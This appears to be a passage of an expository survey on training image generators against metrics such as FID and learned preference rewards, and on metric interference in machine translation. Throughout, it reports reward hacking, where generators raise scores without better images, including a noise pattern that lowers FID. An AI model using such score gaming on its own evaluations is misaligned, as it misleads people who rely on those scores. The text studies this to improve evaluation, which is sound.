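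Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, separated the two numbers. Their method, FD-loss, estimates the means and covariances from many past images but computes gradients only for the current batch. One version keeps the features of recent images in a queue. The other keeps a running average of the mean,

$$\mu_t=\beta\,\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

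and a similar average from which it calculates the covariance. With $\beta=0.999$, each new batch makes up 0.1% of the estimate, and about 63% of the weight falls on the last thousand batches, or roughly a million images. If the running mean of some feature is too low, the gradient pushes every image in the current batch to raise it. No image has a target of its own, and the generator sees no real photographs during this training, only their statistics.

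Yang and colleagues first tried the loss on pMF-B, a generator with 118 million weights that produces an image in one pass. It was already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and had an FID of 3.31. Training on single-batch estimates raised the FID to 3.84, while training on the running average lowered it to 0.81. With a queue of 50,000 images, FID fell to 0.89, but with 500,000, many of the stored features came from an outdated version of the generator, and FID only fell to 1.22.

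### Better scores than real photographs

ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 real photographs has an FID of 1.68 when measured against the training photographs, so a generator with an FID of 0.81 scores better than the real validation photographs. Several generators had already scored below 1.68 without FD-loss, after years in which developers chose methods by their FID.

Generated images can score better than the validation photographs because the test measures distance from the training set's means and covariances, which FD-loss trains the generator to match. Sampling error accounts for part of the validation photographs' score of 1.68, but generated sets of the same size now score as low as 0.72, so much of the rest probably comes from small differences between the training and validation photographs.

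Yang and colleagues used the validation set to put different networks on a common scale. For each network they calculate the ratio

$$\mathrm{FDr}=\frac{\mathrm{FD}(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

which is 1 for the validation photographs. FDr6 is the average of this ratio over six networks. Besides Inception, they are ConvNeXt, a more recent network of the same general type; DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images; and SigLIP and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

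### Train on one network, test on another

The researchers trained copies of pMF-B on different features and tested each copy on all six. Lower is better in every column. The columns between FID and FDr6 show each network's ratio.

| Trained on | FID | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Real validation images) | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
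| (Original generator) | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

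Training on Inception features cut FID by three quarters. Under CLIP, which none of these copies trained on, the ratio fell by only a tenth, from 23.30 to 21.07. Every column improved, so this isn't overoptimization. Yang and colleagues also thought the images looked better, but FID greatly overstated the improvement.

Training on SigLIP instead raised FID from 3.31 to 7.71, while the ratio under CLIP fell by more than half. The researchers judged that the copies trained on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP produced objects with better structure than the copy trained on Inception. A developer selecting by FID would have chosen the original generator over all three.

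The FDr6 average overstates the case for SigLIP over Inception because it includes SigLIP's own score. The two copies tie on the four networks that neither trained on, with the SigLIP copy ahead under DINOv2 and CLIP and the Inception copy ahead under ConvNeXt and MAE. The SigLIP copy leads in the average over those four mostly because of CLIP, which learned from captions as SigLIP did.

FDr6 has other weaknesses as a summary. SigLIP and CLIP make up two thirds of the original generator's total, and Inception only 2%. A very low ratio can also offset a high one. After training on three networks, the largest version of the generator, pMF-H, had a ratio of 0.35 under MAE and 5.77 under CLIP, but its FDr6 was 1.89, which looks close to the 1.00 of real photographs. FDr6 may also make generators look better than they are if they had already learned from some of the same networks in their original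 training. Yang and colleagues recommend it only as a more robust automatic measure than FID, not as a replacement for human judgement.

A very different way of optimizing FID left a similar gap. In *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026) froze a generator that fills in an image patch by patch and trained only a second network, which chooses the order of the patches. They rewarded this second network according to how much each finished image would lower FID. FID fell by 32%, from 4.09 to 2.78, but the average ratio over the five networks other than Inception fell by only 3%, from 13.69 to 13.28.

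### When the loss has to teach everything

Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to turn JiT, another family of generators, into a one-pass generator. JiT normally builds an image over 50 steps, which takes up to 200 passes through the network. Training it on Inception made the six-network average worse.

| Generator | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| JiT-B, 50 steps | 3.71 | 15.65 |
| JiT-B, one pass, trained on Inception | 0.76 | 22.48 |
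| JiT-B, one pass, trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 1.00 | 5.53 |

The Inception version had the best FID of the three, nearly five times better than the original's, but the worst FDr6. The two larger JiT models showed the same pattern, with FDr6 rising from 10.73 to 12.75 and from 7.66 to 10.18.

The comparison with the first row isn't quite fair, since the original takes 200 passes and the trained versions take only one. But the version in the third row also takes one pass and has a much better FDr6, so the choice of features must explain most of the difference between the two one-pass versions.

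Inception training lowered FDr6 for all six generators that already worked in one pass and raised it for all three JiT models. A likely reason is that the JiT models had to learn more from the loss. When the researchers first ran the larger JiT-L in one pass, it had an FID of 292 and its pictures were unrecognisable. The JiT models had no other source for the details that Inception features leave out, while generators that already produced decent pictures in one pass could keep the details they had.

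A generator that starts well can still produce worse images if it is trained too aggressively. As a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. Besides FID, they optimized the Inception Score, which is high when the network classifies each image confidently and the set covers many categories. The Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs. FID also improved, from 3.31 to 2.09, but FDr6 rose to 50.66 and the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours.

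### What people preferred

Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes in Yang and colleagues' preference study. In each trial they saw two unlabelled grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity, or called it a tie. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side.

In one part of the study, participants compared generators trained on Fréchet distances in SigLIP, Inception and MAE features with the original generators. Both versions started from the same random noise. Participants preferred the trained version in all three generator families, including JiT, where the trained version made each image in one pass and the original took 50 steps. Training on a Fréchet distance can therefore produce real gains, as training on LPIPS did.

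In the other part, participants compared generated images with real validation photographs. The trained pMF-H did best of the three generators, but people still preferred the photographs. FID wrongly ranks pMF-H ahead of the photographs (0.77 versus 1.68), while FDr6 ranks them correctly.

The study didn't include a generator trained on Inception alone or SigLIP alone, so the claim that a higher FID can accompany better-looking images rests on how the images looked to the researchers and on the distances computed with the other networks. The votes also concern fidelity within small grids. They don't measure whether a generator covers the full variety of a category, which the Fréchet distance partly measures.

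### Noise that lowers FID

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for direct evidence that a generator can exploit the Fréchet distance, a behavior they call Fréchet hacking. They froze pMF-B and searched for one fixed pattern to add to all its images, optimizing only for lower FID. The pattern they found lowers FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it covers the images with visible fine-grained noise.

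The one-feature example suggests how this can happen. If the generated mean is 9 and the real mean is 10, any pattern that raises the feature by 1 in every image halves the distance from 2 to 1, whether it looks like part of a photograph or like static. The same kind of universal perturbation exploited metrics for single images, but this metric scores whole sets.

They then followed JiT-B during ordinary training on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio got worse by 8.5%. Yang and colleagues compared generators before and after training, so their results can't show when the scores began to move in opposite directions. In this run, it happened during training, with no change in method. A developer watching only FID would have seen no reason to stop. But CLIP is also a learned judge, and no viewers rated the images at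 the two points, so the run doesn't establish that quality fell by a similar amount.

### Features that keep adapting

Gao, Zhou and colleagues blame the fixed features. If a network ignores some kind of flaw, it goes on ignoring it for the whole of training, and the generator has time to drift in that direction. Their remedy, also called AdvFD, keeps the three fixed networks from FD-loss and adds a fourth whose weights change. Training alternates between two updates:

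1. Hold all four networks fixed and update the generator to reduce the distance under each of them.
2. Hold the generator fixed and update the fourth network to increase the distance between real and generated images.

The second update makes the fourth network more sensitive to the remaining differences between generated and real images, and the generator then has to correct those differences. Generative adversarial networks, an older method, also train two networks against each other, but their second network usually gives each image a single score. AdvFD instead uses the fourth network to produce features, which it compares using the Fréchet formula.

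Unless restricted further, the fourth network could increase the distance without finding any new difference, because multiplying all its features by $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$. To prevent this, the researchers rescale the features so that those of real images always have mean zero, variance about 1 and almost no correlation with each other. When they left this step out, FID rose to 10.69 and FDr6 to 58.50.

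They tested the result on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three networks not used in training. The table gives the average ratio over these three.

| Generator | FD-loss | AdvFD |
|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 2.69 | 2.50 |

The gains are large for JiT, at 29% to 41%, and small for pMF. This fits the earlier pattern, since JiT depends more on the loss and gaps in the loss therefore harm it more.

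Two control experiments on JiT-B test whether adapting the fourth network is what helps. When the researchers added the network but froze it, the held-out average was 8.71, slightly worse than with FD-loss alone. When they instead trained with plain FD-loss for as long as AdvFD takes, the average was 8.63. The second control is less informative than it looks, because the longer run failed at its own objective. FID, which was part of that objective, also rose from 1.00 to 1.71, and the mean ratio over the three training networks, calculated from the published averages, rose from 2.6 to 6.8. The run therefore can't show what happens when FD-loss continues to succeed.

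The fourth network worked best when it started as a copy of Inception, the network whose blind spots had allowed the noise pattern. Starting from SigLIP or MAE instead gave held-out averages of about 7.4. This suggests that the problem came more from keeping the features fixed than from Inception itself, although memory limits let the researchers adapt only a small part of SigLIP and MAE.

The evidence for AdvFD consists of Fréchet distances and example images that the researchers compared themselves. No human ratings confirm that people prefer its output, and the JiT-B version, which scores 6.03, remains far from real photographs even on the automatic measure.

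### Is the problem in the features or the formula?

Reducing each set to a mean and a covariance discards information even when the features are good. In *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by describing the features with a mixture of several normal distributions, each with its own mean and covariance. A generator could then no longer match the overall average while getting the separate clusters wrong. After short training runs on Inception features alone, FDr6 was 11.33 with four distributions and 13.05 with one.

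That gain is clear but modest next to the effect of changing the features. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, replacing Inception with three networks lowered FDr6 from 10.81 to 4.20. Zhang, Shi and colleagues get their best result by combining mixtures with three networks, which brings pMF-H to an FDr6 of 1.45, compared with 1.89 for FD-loss.

A better formula doesn't fix the problem of training on a single set of features either. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on DINOv2 features with a loss that compares full distributions, not just their means and covariances. They chose DINOv2 as the hardest case they could find because its features capture far more of an image's content than Inception's do. The generator's score went from 1.81 to 1.01 on a separate distance computed from the same features,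 on which real validation images score 1.00.

By that measure, its images were as good as real ones. Some were hard to tell from photographs, including one of a lizard, but an image of a typewriter still had a keyboard that made no sense. Feng and colleagues conclude that no single network is enough, and they train on ten at once.

### What a lower distance means

The Fréchet distance (FID) can also be misleading when no model is trained on it. When the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses more steps per image, its pictures score higher on ImageReward, a learned judge of human preference. But their FID against COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, gets worse.

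Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain this by splitting the distance into parts. The formula gives the lowest average cost of turning one normal distribution into the other, where the cost of moving a point $x$ to its new position $T(x)$ is the squared distance between them. The part of that cost along a direction $w$ in feature space is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top(x-T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

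For any complete set of perpendicular directions of unit length, these parts add up to the full distance.

With 50 steps, FID was 14.6, and a single direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of it. Lee and Kim compared that direction with directions for 24 concepts, such as brightness or the presence of people, and the closest match was simplicity of composition. The direction runs from scenes cluttered with objects to scenes with a single clear subject. Stable Diffusion's images are simpler than COCO's on average, and they get simpler with more steps. Two thirds of the rise in FID from 15 to 50 steps lies along this direction.

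The label is approximate. Lee and Kim also built a direction for simple composition independently of FID, and it accounts for about two fifths of the rise in FID. They also rely on ImageReward for their claim that the pictures improved. Still, much of that rise seems to reflect a difference in subject matter that few viewers would call a flaw.

The effect of more steps on FID depends on the comparison set. FID also rose against Flickr photographs and ImageNet, hardly changed against a collection of images chosen for their visual appeal, and fell against two collections of faces. The generated images changed in a similar direction each time, which took them further from some collections and closer to others.

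A drop in FID can therefore mean that the images look more real, or that their subjects are closer to those of the comparison set. A generator trained to lower FID against COCO could do so by cluttering its scenes. Training with FD-loss on ImageNet allows less of this because each image's category is fixed in advance, but backgrounds, framing and the number of objects can still shift within a category.

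The choice of features matters for video as well. The usual Fréchet distance for video uses features from I3D, a network that recognises actions, and barely responds to flicker. Lee and Kim made real clips flicker by adding motion blur of a fixed severity, redrawn at random for each frame. They then measured how much of the clips' distance from the originals lay along the main direction in feature space associated with that flicker. The share was 2% under I3D and 47% under VideoMAE-v2, a newer network.

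## What happens when image generators are trained on predicted human preference?

A preference reward model takes a written request (the prompt) and an image, and predicts how much people would like the image as a response. It is meant to measure whether the picture shows what the user asked for, which the Fréchet distance can't do. Developers train the model on people's choices between images, so its score should track quality more closely than a distance between network features does.

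Several teams have confirmed with human raters that training a generator on predicted human preference improves its images. The size of the gain depends heavily on which judge measures it, however, so a rise in the training score may not show how much better the images have become.

### From votes to a reward

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the image $y_w$ that a person chose and the image $y_l$ that they rejected. The reward model $r$ learns to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, which *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes as the typical objective:

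$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The value of $\sigma$ is the predicted probability that people choose $y_w$. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen image leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores for images made from the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the votes don't determine whether a 5 for a portrait means the same as a 5 for a landscape.

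PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score), two widely used reward models, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger reward model. They fine-tuned a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare images from two unnamed generators.

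### Raising the reward and limiting drift

Most current image generators turn random noise into a picture over several steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, added fresh noise at each step so that one prompt produces a group of different images. Training then uses the same normalized reward that Berdoz and colleagues used for speech. The full objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

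where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from it. Both models add the same amount of normally distributed noise at each step, so the divergence for one step is simply

$$\frac{\|m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2s^2}$$

Here $m$ is each model's average next image, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the difference between the two models' average next images quadruples the penalty.

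Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. Without the penalty, automatic quality scores didn't fall, but the variety of the images collapsed. PickScore rates each image on its own, so it can't measure variety. With a suitable penalty, training took longer but reached a similar reward while preserving image quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stopping training early would. This differs from what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for language models.

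The penalty sometimes lowers the reward only slightly. In a comparison in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. But the penalty's strength, $\beta$, affects the severity of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without achieving its purpose. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes versions of the generator SDXL as severely reward-hacked at a $\beta$ of 250, moderately at 500 and mildly at 750. *GARDO* (2025) confirms that the penalty reduces reward hacking but reports that it also slows learning significantly.

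### What different rewards do to the images

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared a preference reward with two rewards for matching the prompt. The preference reward, HPS, also favours attractive images. Of the other two, Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, and ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They trained the generator Janus-Pro on each reward for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight scores.

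| Training reward | Images | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Vivid, oversaturated | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Grounding DINO, ORM |
| Grounding DINO | Simple scenes centred on objects | Grounding DINO | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |
| ORM | Simple scenes centred on objects | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |

The Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive an image is, and DeQA measures image quality without a reference image. Scores from PickScore and two other judges did not rise consistently under any reward. The HPS run was the least stable, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

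Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked saturated and unrealistic. All four versions also made structural mistakes, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues describe the reward hacking as pervasive, but their benchmark results are more mixed. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the images for consistency with the prompt (70% of the total), realism (20%) and aesthetics (10%). The last two columns show the totals after adding the artifact reward described below.

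| Training reward | Small model (1B) | Large model (7B) | Small, with artifact reward | Large, with artifact reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.469 | | |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.380 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.469 | 0.382 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 | 0.396 | 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.516 | 0.401 | 0.523 |

By this measure, every reward improved the small model, but HPS made the large one worse. HPS lowered the large model's realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and raised its aesthetics from 0.553 to 0.653. A weaker generator probably has more flaws that even a crude reward helps to correct. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO beat either reward alone at both sizes, although the visible artifacts remained.

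### A small reward for detecting artifacts

Hong and colleagues tested whether existing judges notice structural mistakes, using 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, but human annotators had marked only one as containing artifacts. A judge received one point for scoring the unmarked image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Judge | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
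|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS performed close to chance, and MANIQA and the Aesthetic Score scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would easily explain. Grounding DINO and ORM were correct about three quarters of the time when they scored the two images differently, but they tied on most pairs, so they provided little training signal against artifacts.

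ArtifactReward, the researchers' own judge, asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is

$$R=\frac{p_{\mathrm{no}}}{p_{\mathrm{yes}}+p_{\mathrm{no}}}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{yes}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{no}}$ are the model's probabilities for the two answers. The researchers tuned only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. An automatic procedure collected the images that the current wording got wrong, used a language model to analyse the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that predicted the labels best. The final question names specific faults, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

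Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept these 200 images separate from the test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be too high. But adding ArtifactReward to the training reward raised the GPT-4o total in every case. For the large model trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.475 to 0.661, while aesthetics fell from 0.653 to 0.582. On a second benchmark, scored by two fine-tuned models, most of the gains were small.

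People labelled the artifact pairs, but only models judged the trained generators. The evidence that training with ArtifactReward produces better pictures therefore relies on answers about realism from GPT-4o, which is itself a vision-language model.

### Near-ties and global ceilings

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, looked for the cause of reward hacking in the training method. Training the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, a version of HPS, oversaturated its images, and training it on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The model trained on HPSv2 followed prompts worse than the original, yet it scored higher on PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score, none of which it was trained on.

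They blame reward normalization. Suppose four images have rewards of 0.280, 0.281, 0.281 and 0.282. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these near-ties into −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so training responds to a difference of 0.001 as strongly as it would to a large one.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. An image's win rate is the share of the other images in its group that it beats in pairwise comparisons. On a prompt-following benchmark rated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the generator scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training with UnifiedReward and 69.5 after training with Pref-GRPO. But Pref-GRPO normalizes its win rates in the same way, so near-ties still produce full-size updates. The gain may come from more reliable comparisons or from the change of judge, since Pref-GRPO uses UnifiedReward-Think to compare images.

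Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, point to differences between prompts. When developers combine several rewards $R_k$ with weights $w_k$, they often minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(y)=C-\sum_k w_kR_k(y)$$

where $C$ is one upper limit for all prompts. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest achievable score varied from prompt to prompt. In an invented example, the best acceptable picture of a plain white cup scores 0.70 and the best neon city scores 0.95. With a ceiling of 0.95, training treats the perfect cup as unfinished and keeps changing it. Any image that scores above every acceptable cup is, by definition, not an acceptable cup.

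This reasoning identifies a real problem, but the cause is the lack of a stopping point for each prompt in the loss, not the ceiling. The ceiling $C$ is a constant, so changing its value wouldn't affect the gradient or the course of training.

Ba and colleagues' method, PG-OT, scores 50 images for each prompt in advance and keeps the Pareto front, the images that no other image beats on one reward without losing on another. Training then moves the scores of weaker images toward that front. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks the images for known artifacts and removes the reward that seems responsible. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving ICT and HP, two rewards from the team's earlier work. The team had classed HPS and CLIP as weak in advance because these rewards predicted human choices with 73% and 60% accuracy, compared with 88% for ICT and HP. One of the two test collections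 also came from the team's earlier work, which may favour ICT and HP.

To compare methods, they counted how often the new image beat the original generator's image on all four rewards at once.

| Method | Better on all four rewards |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum with a global ceiling | 13.4% |
| Weighted sum with a ceiling for each prompt | 13.7% |
| Separate ceiling for each prompt and reward | 10.8% |
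| Pareto fronts alone | 7.4% |
| Pareto fronts, with GPT-4o removing rewards | 14.9% |
| Full method | 17.1% |

Changing only the ceilings either barely helped or made the result worse. The largest improvement came from adding the check that removes bad rewards, so the results support dropping weak judges more strongly than the explanation about ceilings.

### Preference along the training run

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, on predicted preference alone. They compared five checkpoints with the original generator, using Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose the better image. The reward kept rising while the win rate levelled off and then fell, the same pattern as in the overoptimization curves for language models. With the Arena reward, the best checkpoint won 51% of comparisons. With PickScore, no checkpoint won more than 46%.

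The separate ratings suggest that training on the Arena reward went wrong because the images left out more and more of what the prompt asked for, even though they stayed at least as attractive as before. With a single score, a gain in beauty can outweigh a missing object.

The stronger generator Ideogram-4 did worse, winning only 27% of comparisons after training on the Arena reward and 33% after training on PickScore, even with an extra reward for rendering text correctly. This fits the pattern in the two sizes of Janus-Pro. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which used older generators, found relatively little reward hacking with PickScore.

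These curves show a model's preferences rather than people's. GPT-5.4 reversed the order of the chosen FLUX.2-dev checkpoints, giving the one trained on the Arena reward a 42% win rate and the one trained on PickScore 52%. A win rate near 50% is therefore too uncertain to show whether preference training slightly helped or hurt.

Ba and colleagues had human experts identify when reward hacking began, but for only one prompt. The experts placed it at step 200 and attributed it to HPS. The average rewards showed no clear break at that point. HPS was slightly lower at step 200 than at step 100 and kept falling, so a developer watching for a suspiciously high HPS score would have missed the problem.

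### Gains that people confirmed

Ban and colleagues got much better results by adding rewards for following the prompt. A language model turned each of 10,000 prompts into about 18 yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answered them for every generated image. The share of "yes" answers became a second reward. A third reward penalized unrequested additions, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence.

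An audit of 205 failures then found two recurring problems: garbled text, and photographic images where the prompt had asked for another style. The researchers added detectors for both. When a detector fires, it cancels any positive preference reward for that image, but passing earns no extra reward. The generator won 63% of comparisons judged by Gemini with this veto, and 53% when passing the detectors counted as another reward. The final version averages the weights of a model trained with the detectors and one trained without them.

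Arena users then compared the results with images from other generators, without knowing which generator made which image. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4, trained without the detectors, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, and a 20-point lead means winning about 53%. This smaller gain is only slightly larger than its margin of error.

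These are real human preferences, but Arena users also supplied the votes used to train the reward. The result shows that this site's users like the new images, but other groups might not. Arena users never rated the versions trained on preference alone, so the evidence that the extra rewards were necessary comes from Gemini and GPT-5.4.

More votes made the Arena reward a better training target, though the improvement was uneven. Reward models trained on 10,000, 100,000, 500,000 and 5.6 million votes led to win rates of 54%, 61%, 61% and 64%, as judged by Gemini.

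*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports that preference training improved FLUX.1-dev more than threefold on human ratings of realism and aesthetic quality. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people compared three methods of training on PickScore without knowing which was which, and the paper's new method received 51% of their preferences. This identifies the best of the three methods, but the comparison left out the original generator, so it can't show that any of them improved the images.

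### How much better?

Ba and colleagues' study allows a direct comparison between reward scores and human preferences. Ten annotators preferred PG-OT's images to those of the original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, in 76% of comparisons. The study used 300 prompts, but every published percentage is a multiple of 1/93, so each probably comes from only 93 comparisons. That would give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

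| Judge | Share of comparisons in which PG-OT beat the original |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 44% |
| ICT | 56% |
| HPS | 62% |
| People | 76% |
| HP | 85% |

The rewards and the people judged images from different sets of prompts, which may explain part of the spread. But all four rewards judged the same images, so a developer could report a slight decline or an overwhelming improvement depending on which reward they chose. HP, which gave the highest figure, was also one of the two rewards that PG-OT kept as training targets to the end.

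HPS also ranks two of the trained generators in the opposite order from people. The generator trained on HPS alone scored higher than the original generator on HPS for 88% of prompts, compared with 62% for PG-OT, but people preferred PG-OT to the HPS-only generator in 74% of comparisons.

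## Can a judge that was not optimized be trusted if it resembles the one that was?

A gain on the target judge is easier to believe if it also appears on a second judge that was not used in training or selection. This check is less useful if the two judges overrate the same outputs, because optimizing a system for one then raises its score on both.

### How much of the error carries over

The model behind the best-of-100 example extends to two judges. They score an output of quality $Q$ as

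$$S_1=Q+E_1,\qquad S_2=Q+E_2$$

Both errors have mean zero and variance $\mathrm{var}(E)$, and neither depends on quality. Their correlation with each other is $r$. The developer selects outputs by $S_1$, the target judge's score. As before, the prediction of $S_2$ from $S_1$ uses their covariance divided by $\mathrm{var}(S_1)$. Quality contributes $\mathrm{var}(Q)$ to that covariance and the errors contribute $r\,\mathrm{var}(E)$, so

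$$\mathbb{E}[S_2\mid S_1=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(Q)+r\,\mathrm{var}(E)}{\mathrm{var}(Q)+\mathrm{var}(E)}$$

With both variances equal to 1, the best of 100 candidates has these averages:

| Correlation of errors, $r$ | Quality | Target judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 0.25 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 2.66 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 3.55 |

The second judge repeats a share $r$ of the target judge's overstatement. If its errors are independent of the target judge's, its average score is correct, even if it is no more accurate than the target judge. If the two judges' errors differ in size, the second judge's overstatement also grows in proportion to its own errors, so an accurate related judge overstates less than an inaccurate one.

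A related judge can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a rival system, not tuned to either judge, has an average quality of 2.2. The second judge scores the rival 2.2 on average, but with $r=0.5$ it scores the tuned system 2.66 and ranks the worse system first. The second judge gets the order right only if $r$ is below about 0.24.

The correlation between the two judges' scores doesn't determine $r$, because good judges also agree when they are right. If quality and error have equal variance, a correlation of 0.75 means $r$ is 0.5, but if quality has three times the variance of error, the same correlation means $r$ is zero.

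### Metric interference in machine translation

Translation researchers have many learned metrics, often trained on similar data, and they use them to build systems as well as to compare them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the resulting problem metric interference. A metric $M$ normally scores a system's translation $h(x)$ of a text $x$ against a reference translation $y$:

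$$\hat q=M(x,\,h(x),\,y)$$

Interference occurs when a metric $M'$ has influenced the translation,

$$\hat q=M(x,\,h(x;M'),\,y)$$

and $M'$ is either $M$ itself or a metric with similar errors. The interference is direct if $M'$ chooses among finished translations, and indirect if it affects the system's weights, for example by filtering the training data.

Pombal and colleagues tested both kinds on translation between English and German and between English and Chinese, using nine metrics. Two, BLEU and chrF, count words or characters that match the reference. The other seven are neural networks.

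In a test of indirect interference, four versions of a small language model were each trained on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample, and the other three used the examples that CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scored highest. In English-to-Chinese translation, each of these metrics gave its best score to the model trained on the examples it had selected, but nearly all the other metrics also rated the filtered models above the one trained on the random sample.

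The results for other languages were less consistent. From German to English, the models trained on data selected with xCOMET and MetricX did worse than the model trained on randomly selected data, even when scored with the metric used to select their data. From English to German, filtering with xCOMET raised scores on both versions of xCOMET, including the one not used for filtering, but lowered scores on COMET, CometKiwi, BLEU and chrF. A developer who checked one version of xCOMET against the other would have seen both scores rise.

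For direct interference, the researchers used a stronger translation model to produce 20 candidates for each sentence. They then chose one by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate against the others as if those were references and keeps the one with the highest average score.

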